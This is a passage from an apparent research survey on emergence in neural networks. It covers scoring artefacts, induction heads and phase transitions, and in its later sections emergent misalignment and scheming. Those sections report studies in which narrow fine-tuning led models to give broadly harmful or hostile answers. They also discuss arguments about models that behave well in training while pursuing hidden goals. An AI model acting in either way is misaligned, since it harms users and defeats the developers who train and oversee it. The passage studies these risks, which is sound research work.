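In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability p of each token being right | Loss per token, −ln p | Whole answer right |
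|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% gets every question wrong on a 200-question test about four times in five, so the ability seems to be absent.

The same reasoning can be tried on three-digit addition. If an answer consists of four equally difficult digits, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. The number of parameters roughly doubled between the first two models and rose 13-fold between the last two, so accuracy per digit did not improve faster as the models grew. This calculation is rough, because carrying makes errors in neighbouring digits depend on each other, but it shows that little of the jump needs a special explanation.

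When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, progress looked smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks just by choosing a harsh score. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case. If a continuous score Z improves gradually but a test records only whether Z exceeds a pass mark, the pass rate can rise steeply as typical scores approach the mark.

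Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is only one edit away from correct but is off by 7,000. They also note that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The first objection matters to anyone who needs correct sums, but it does not count against the claim that the network itself changed gradually.

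Another objection is to the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They called a result emergent only if the range of scores was at least 100 times the median difference between successive models. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify. They give scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% as an example of a jump that the rule excludes. The range is 85 points and the median difference is 10 points, so the ratio is 8.5, which is also below their own lower limit of 20. It seems that no such ratio can determine whether a result is emergent when there are only a few models to compare.

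### Jumps that survive a gentler score

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every case of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss usually improved smoothly where accuracy jumped. But scores that give partial credit also jumped on four tasks: modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, translation between French and English, and transcription into the phonetic alphabet.

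In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by training loss instead of size. They tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On several tasks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for all three sizes, and then rose. The rise also appeared when they measured performance by the probability a model gave to the correct choice, which changes continuously.

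This result makes the role of size much less mysterious, since a small model can reach the same loss if it trains on enough data. But loss does not fully predict ability. Berti and colleagues report later work in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities after a change in the type of data.

A 2025 study of factual memory by Gu and colleagues comes closer to an explanation. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, or above a critical model size, it memorised many. The transition also appeared in the loss. In their theory, a model has limited capacity, which goes first to whatever lowers the total loss most, so facts that appear too rarely get none.

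### Two models of the same size

Most scaling curves plot one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the networks on numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for networks that could add the longer numbers and one for those that could not.

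As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose successful networks score 90% and unsuccessful ones 5%. If the share that succeeds rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trains a single network of each size will probably see a sudden jump in score, and someone who uses a different random seed may see it at another size.

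Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst digit of each answer, which changes continuously. The two clusters remained, so they were not an effect of scoring. As size increased, successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers, although most networks of that depth still failed. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which it shows on a single curve of performance against size.

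Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took existing models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, and trained them again on news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, models with half a billion parameters again split into two clusters, and the split was visible in the loss. The weaker cluster scored near 0%, below guessing, because its models did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so much of the difference was in learning the format rather than in knowledge of the subjects. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached at least about the level of guessing.

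This may also explain why a much larger comparison found no jumps. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public scores for 1,186 models on six tests and for 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found that performance changed gradually with size on all twelve. An average over thousands of models will be smooth even if each model acquires an ability abruptly, as long as they do so at different sizes.

### Induction heads

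In the dispute over emergent abilities, researchers compare the behaviour of finished models. They can also follow one model through training and look for a change in its circuits. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues did this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) for a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

An attention head is a part of a transformer that, at each token, assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings forward information from those with high weights. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Ashworth" and, some pages later, "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Ashworth" carries the record "after Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches this record, gives "Ashworth" a high weight and raises its probability as the next token. The induction head needs the earlier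 head's output, so ordinary single-layer transformers do not form this circuit.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it gives high attention weight to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token more likely as the next prediction. Because the sequences are random, a network cannot pass this test by remembering common phrases, and the circuit applies the same rule whatever the tokens are.

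The researchers also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it receives more of a text, without any change to its weights. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, so a more negative number means the earlier text helps more. In models with at least two layers, most of this ability developed during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a bump.

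Because the coincidence in timing could have another cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of their transformers so that induction heads could form earlier or later, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. They rate the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models, where other circuits may develop at the same time. Their broader hypothesis, that induction heads or similar circuits provide most in-context learning at every size, is therefore much less certain than the account of simple copying.

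Induction heads would not count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because even very small models acquire them. They fit the second sense in the table better, since one can use a short rule to predict how the network continues a random repeated sequence, without listing its weights.

### Watching circuits form

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with repeated training. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated series of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so at widely different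 times, with larger ones learning earlier on average.

In a single training run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the network and the next. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to concentrating them on the relevant tokens. To test whether this change caused the jump, the researchers copied attention weights from the network saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it. Doing this for up to 16 heads reproduced most of the jump, so the earlier network already had nearly everything else it needed.

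This test has two limits. The researchers chose the heads because changing them had the largest effect. Most of the copies were also 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on a task with a known solution. The input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three of them, so each output had 560 possible sets of inputs. The loss fell in steps, one each time the network found the inputs for an output bit. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. The delay therefore came from finding where to attend, much as the delay in learning sparse parity comes from finding the relevant bits. A network that mixes its inputs without attention learned the correct pattern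 about ten times as efficiently, so how easily a network finds a solution depends on its architecture as well as on the task.

Circuits whose parts depend on one another can form suddenly under smooth rules. The two-weight network from the section on image classifiers, with loss ½(ab − 1)², is a simple example. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither grows quickly while both are small. If both start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 1, the product ab takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If both start at 0.001, reaching 0.1 takes 5.8 units, but the rise to 0.9 still takes 2.2. Induction heads also need two parts that work together, although their formation involves many more weights.

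*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that continuous scores, the loss on single examples and internal representations can also change sharply during individual training runs. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

### What a phase transition would require

Researchers often call these sudden changes phase transitions. A phase transition in physics requires an order parameter, a control parameter and a large-system limit, as well as a steep curve. McKenzie notes that finding the right order parameter for a material can take Nobel Prize-winning insight, and that researchers have no agreed equivalent for the abilities of language models.

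Accuracy is a poor candidate because its rise can sharpen for reasons unrelated to the network, such as the length of the answers. If every token of an answer must be right, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as p, the probability of getting each token right, increases from 0.794 to 0.990 for answers of ten tokens, but only from 0.977 to 0.999 for answers of 100 tokens. For infinitely long answers, the rise would be perfectly sharp even if the network improved smoothly.

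The control parameter is also unclear. Unlike temperature, which is a single number, the "scale" of a language model combines parameters, data and computation, and the data are highly structured. It matters which of these goes to infinity. In the grokking theory of Rubin and colleagues, for example, the networks, inputs and data sets all grow together.

For induction heads, one could use the weight that a head gives to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Other possibilities are the spread of a head's attention, which Baherwani and colleagues measured, and the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory. The decisive test would be whether the change takes up an ever smaller fraction of training as models grow. The finding that larger models acquire an ability earlier doesn't answer this, because it concerns when the jump happens rather than how much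 of training it takes up.

### Fewer variables, and more with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that accuracy curves, whether smooth or abrupt, are the wrong evidence for emergence. In their view, a network has an emergent ability only if it has formed a small number of internal variables that explain the ability without the details of the weights, as fluid dynamics explains the flow of a liquid without tracking its molecules. Their signs of emergence include a new internal organisation as a system grows, a compressed representation that the system actually uses, and success on tasks that differ in kind from those it was trained on.

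They set a higher standard for emergence in trained networks than in crystals. The atoms in quartz all follow the same simple laws, and nobody selected them for the crystal's electrical properties. Training adjusts each weight separately, using text that already contains much human knowledge, so an ability might come from the data piece by piece without any compact mechanism. An ability built this way could still appear suddenly, because a program may work only once its last instruction is in place. By this standard, the single mutation that completed EQU in a digital organism would not show emergence merely because the function appeared at once.

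Krakauer and colleagues' best candidates for emergence are still uncertain. One is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal map of the board. They consider this suggestive, but a later study described the map as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and they think the evidence that the network relies on the map is weak.

Berti and colleagues turn the argument into three questions: does a simple circuit track the ability, does changing the circuit change the behaviour, and can one predict the behaviour from the circuit without the weights? The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition does well on all three, as do induction heads for copying in small models. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly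 recommends interventions on the mechanism, as well as checks with other scores and prompts.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, does not accept the stricter definition. He argues that networks show genuine emergence, as in physics and biology, because an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron. He considers the argument about metrics a distraction from this. His point is sound for the first sense of the word, but it applies too broadly to distinguish one ability from another. For example, a network that has memorised random labels also spreads its answers over many weights, even though it has found no general rule.

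Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A calculator is highly capable but cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. A mathematician is usually poor at calculation but can apply one idea, such as the inverse-square law, to gravity, electricity, light and sound. They see language models as closer to a huge collection of calculators, and cite researchers at Anthropic who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple contexts.

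One reply is that the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a network has compressed. The rotation algorithm, unlike memorising, does not need larger weights as examples are added, so gradient descent can find a solution that handles more examples with fewer resources, at least in small networks. Whether the same is true of most abilities in large models is unknown. It is also debatable whether intelligence should depend on the resources a system uses. Many people would call a system intelligent if it solved new problems of every kind using vast resources, but Krakauer and colleagues would have to call it only capable.

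Claims about what language models cannot do go out of date quickly. In 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that, without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. Berti and colleagues doubt that this applies to later models, which are far more capable. The September 2025 claim that emergent intelligence is unproven in language models is harder to check against newer scores, because scores measure capability and the claim concerns how few concepts a model uses to achieve it.

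Krakauer and colleagues give one testable example. Monkeys and humans can learn by trial and error which of two sets of symbol pairs currently applies, and a particular pattern of activity then develops across many neurons. A human can acquire the same pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation. They wrote that nobody had yet shown the equivalent in a language model. In-context learning is an obvious place to look, since a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers could give a model either a short explanation or many examples and compare the resulting internal representations.

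## Fine-tuned language models: predicting which behaviour training selects

Developers usually adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users had not asked for. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers, such as dangerous advice or hostility towards people, to some questions unrelated to programming.

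This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is "emergent" mainly in the sense that nobody expected it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team discovered it by accident. It is therefore a good test of whether the explanations from the earlier cases have predicted anything since its discovery.

### The experiment and its controls

A second language model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (agreement with human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards to showcase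 the effect, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions fixed in advance.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two control datasets did not produce the effect. One contained secure code, and in the other, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, such as a security course. The educational control is more informative because its code is nearly the same as in the main experiment, but the answers give users what they asked for instead of harming them.

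Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also obtained it by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so damage to safety training cannot be the whole cause.

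The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each of its own answers. A score contains far less information than a written example. They therefore suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already had an internal representation of it.

### Two changes that fit the same examples

A model can fit the insecure code through a narrow change that affects only its programming or a broad change that makes its answers more harmful in general. The training examples contain only programming, so they don't distinguish between the two.

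A model with two weights shows how training could select the broad change. Suppose every prompt has a general feature of strength 3, because it asks an assistant for help, and programming prompts also have a feature of strength 1. If fine-tuning changes the weights on these two features by a and b, it adds 3a + b to the harmfulness of programming answers and 3a to the harmfulness of all other answers. The training examples require only that 3a + b = 1.

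| Solution | a | b | Change in programming answers | Change in other answers | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Found by gradient descent from zero | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

As in the image classifier example, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, and here most of that solution's effect applies to every prompt. The broad solution is therefore more efficient than the narrow one, and also more stable. Disturbing the weights by a tenth of their length changes the programming answers by at most 0.32 in the narrow solution and 0.1 in the broad one.

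Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported a similar result for real language models in 2026. They penalised changes to the model's other answers to obtain a narrow solution, then compared it with the broad one. The broad solution had a lower loss and withstood disturbance better. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text, which suggests that the original training had made this direction important.

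These measurements came after researchers already knew that training usually selects the broad solution, so efficiency and stability explain the effect but did not predict it. The two-weight model has the same weakness, because its result depends on the strengths of the features. If the general feature had strength 1 and the programming feature strength 3, other answers would change by only 0.1. To predict how far misalignment will spread, researchers would have to measure the strengths of such features before training.

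The explanation implies that ordinary training should rarely find a narrow solution that fits the training data equally well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run with a lower training loss than another run but clearly better answers to unrelated questions. They found no convincing example, and the apparent exceptions shrank as they tested more answers. This supports the explanation, but only for one model and one dataset.

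### A sudden turn during training

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created small models in which researchers can study the effect with little compute. They called these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. The team fine-tuned the models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and found that a very small change to a model was enough to produce the effect.

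In the smallest version, fine-tuning leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two vectors, b and a. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + b(a·x).

The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, and b determines what the change adds. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, training adjusts 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million.

With so few numbers, researchers can follow the path of training closely. They take one of the vectors, written v(t) at step t, and calculate the cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t). The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns through a right angle and +1 if it reverses direction. Turner's team found that the direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, and called this a phase transition.

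In 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch tried to make the comparison with physics more precise by defining order parameters for the change. These were properties described in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and a language model rated answers from different points in training on each one. Arnold and Lörch then calculated how much of the total change in the answers each property accounted for. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% and changed last, after style and persona.

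The change in behaviour also came well after the slope of the loss had peaked. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch's result therefore suggests that the peak could serve as an early warning. These order parameters distinguish a model's behaviour before and after the change, but they describe transitions that had already occurred and do not show that the change becomes sharper as models grow.

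Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether two such signals, a sharp turn in the vectors and a peak in the slope of the loss, coincide with misalignment. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on harmful financial advice, then on sound advice, then on harmful advice again. The model became misaligned. The vectors turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not match the change in the model's answers, and the later phases had no comparable turn. The slope of the loss had only one clear peak, at about the same step, which Rao and colleagues considered spurious. On this evidence, neither signal reliably predicts misalignment.

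Rao and colleagues also found an error that could affect other experiments. Just 40 examples of sound advice seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted further misalignment. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o trained on insecure code. Their model and data were different, so the new result does not refute theirs, but similar experiments should control for the length of answers.

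### Replications in other models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed.

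In the affected runs, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task at the last saved step before the difference became significant. By step 8 of 40, for example, the model with 671 billion parameters had learned 93 to 100% of the task but was not measurably misaligned. Learning the task first and becoming misaligned later resembles grokking. Some of the delay could come from the statistical test, because a gradual change takes time to become significant.

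The type of data seems to matter at least as much as the size of the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned early in training. Medical advice is closer than code is to the test questions about harm and safety, so this is a weaker test of how far the effect spreads. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 16.67% to 35% of cases across four open models, while fine-tuning on aligned answers rarely produced any.

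The educational control did not replicate in a 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned on the original datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Such low rates are weak evidence that the educational version causes more misalignment, but they do not confirm that the stated purpose of the code removes the effect in a model of this size.

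Different experiments may also measure different things. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misconduct separately, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Domingues and colleagues add that the evidence for different explanations comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

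### Forecasts from the original model

A stronger test is to use measurements from a model before fine-tuning to predict which prompts will later produce harmful answers. Li and colleagues used activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it reads a text. They averaged the activations for the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset and measured how far 822 other prompts were from this average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to produce more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. The same correlation was −0.07 for answers given before fine-tuning.

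This is the most direct forecast so far, but the correlation of −0.73 probably overstates its accuracy. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. The forecast identifies which prompts will be affected most, but not which models will become misaligned.

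They also tested Soligo and Turner's earlier finding that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. The finding held for different kinds of harmful advice. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

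*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) examined whether insecure programs and harmful answers have similar gradients. If both change the weights in similar directions, training on one should make the other more likely. In one model, a random insecure program had a gradient closer to those of harmful answers than a random secure program did in 86.5% of comparisons. In another model the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance. These models had already become misaligned, however, so the result is not a forecast of misalignment.

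Nadaf made a similar comparison at the first training step. Insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than the educational version did, but ordinary conversation pushed it more than either, so the push by itself doesn't identify harmful data.

Nadaf also tested a version of the volume explanation, in which misalignment lies along an unusually flat direction of the loss, so the weights could move that way without raising the loss much. Near a normal minimum, the loss rises as the square of the distance, while along a flat direction it rises as a higher power. Nadaf measured a power of 2.001, and the total curvature was about seven times that of randomly chosen directions. This is evidence against a flat direction in that one model before fine-tuning. Soligo and Turner compared solutions after fine-tuning, so the result does not contradict theirs.

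### Counting goals

Predicting what training selects is harder when the candidate models behave identically throughout training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. One argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of goals that could lead to it. A model with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to behave well during training, if it understands that training could otherwise change its goal. Far fewer goals would make a model value good behaviour for its own sake. If training selects among all the goals that lead to good performance, it may therefore select one that leads to scheming.

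The strict form of the argument treats every goal as equally likely. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser form, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is a reason why training would avoid it. His estimate of the probability, a personal judgement rather than the result of a count, is roughly 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

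Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. The modular addition network, for example, filled in the unseen answers correctly, although almost every way of filling them in is wrong. Belrose and Pope also object to treating possibilities as equally likely just because we know of no difference between them. They doubt that a model has inner goals separate from its behaviour, and if it does not, there may be nothing definite to count.

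One response is that today's networks generalise partly because engineers spent decades finding methods that work, whereas nobody has comparable experience with preventing scheming. This is only partly convincing, because the image classifiers in the earlier experiments generalised almost as well without weight decay, although their designs still came from long experience.

Another response, which seems stronger, is that researchers usually test generalisation on new examples of the same kind, and a scheming model would pass that test as well as an honest one. So although the success of neural networks refutes the assumption that all solutions are equally likely, it does not show whether training favours honesty over scheming.

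Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to the creationist calculation that functional proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Both ignore the local rule that guides the search, as Levinthal's estimate did. But unlike natural selection, which can separate working proteins from useless ones, training cannot separate an honest model from a scheming one if both give the same answers.

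### What one counts

*counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general form of these arguments, which includes the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Whether there is such a reason depends on how one assigns probabilities. Suppose, for example, that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two metres. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides of at most one metre. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. We cannot tell by counting which assumption is right, because that depends on how the factory works.

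Emergent misalignment shows why counting goals described in words is a poor way to predict what fine-tuning will do. Domingues and colleagues sort prompts into 15 subjects. Fine-tuning on one subject leaves a model free to be harmful or harmless in each of the other 14, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns. If all were equally likely, a model would usually become harmful in about half of the other subjects. Fine-tuning on secure code does not have this effect, even though it leaves the other subjects just as free. The count ignores how the model behaved before fine-tuning and which changes the data make easy.

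Volume in parameter space is a better measure. It removes much of the conflict with generalisation, since simple rules tend to occupy more volume. But it could support either side of the argument about scheming. If there were a million scheming goals for every honest one, but each scheming model needed 20 more binary choices to specify, each would occupy about a millionth of the volume of an honest one, and the advantage in numbers would disappear. A scheming model might need extra machinery to reason about its training, and an honest one might need a more detailed representation of what its developers want, but nobody has measured either requirement.

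The probability that training produces a behaviour depends on volume, the starting point, the data and the number of steps. In the binary perceptron, algorithms find solutions in rare dense regions, although isolated solutions are far more numerous. At step 8, Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model had almost mastered writing insecure code and showed no measurable misalignment. By the end of training, it was broadly misaligned. The volumes of the narrow and broad solutions were the same at both times, so volume alone cannot explain the change.

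The order of events could matter for scheming in a similar way. A model might learn to do what its developers want before it understands that it is in training, and the loss would then do little to change it. Or it might first acquire some other long-term goal and then behave well for strategic reasons, after which the loss would no longer correct the goal. Experiments could in principle show which order is more common, but the tests for emergent misalignment would not be enough, because they rate a model's answers, and a scheming model could give the same answers as an honest one.
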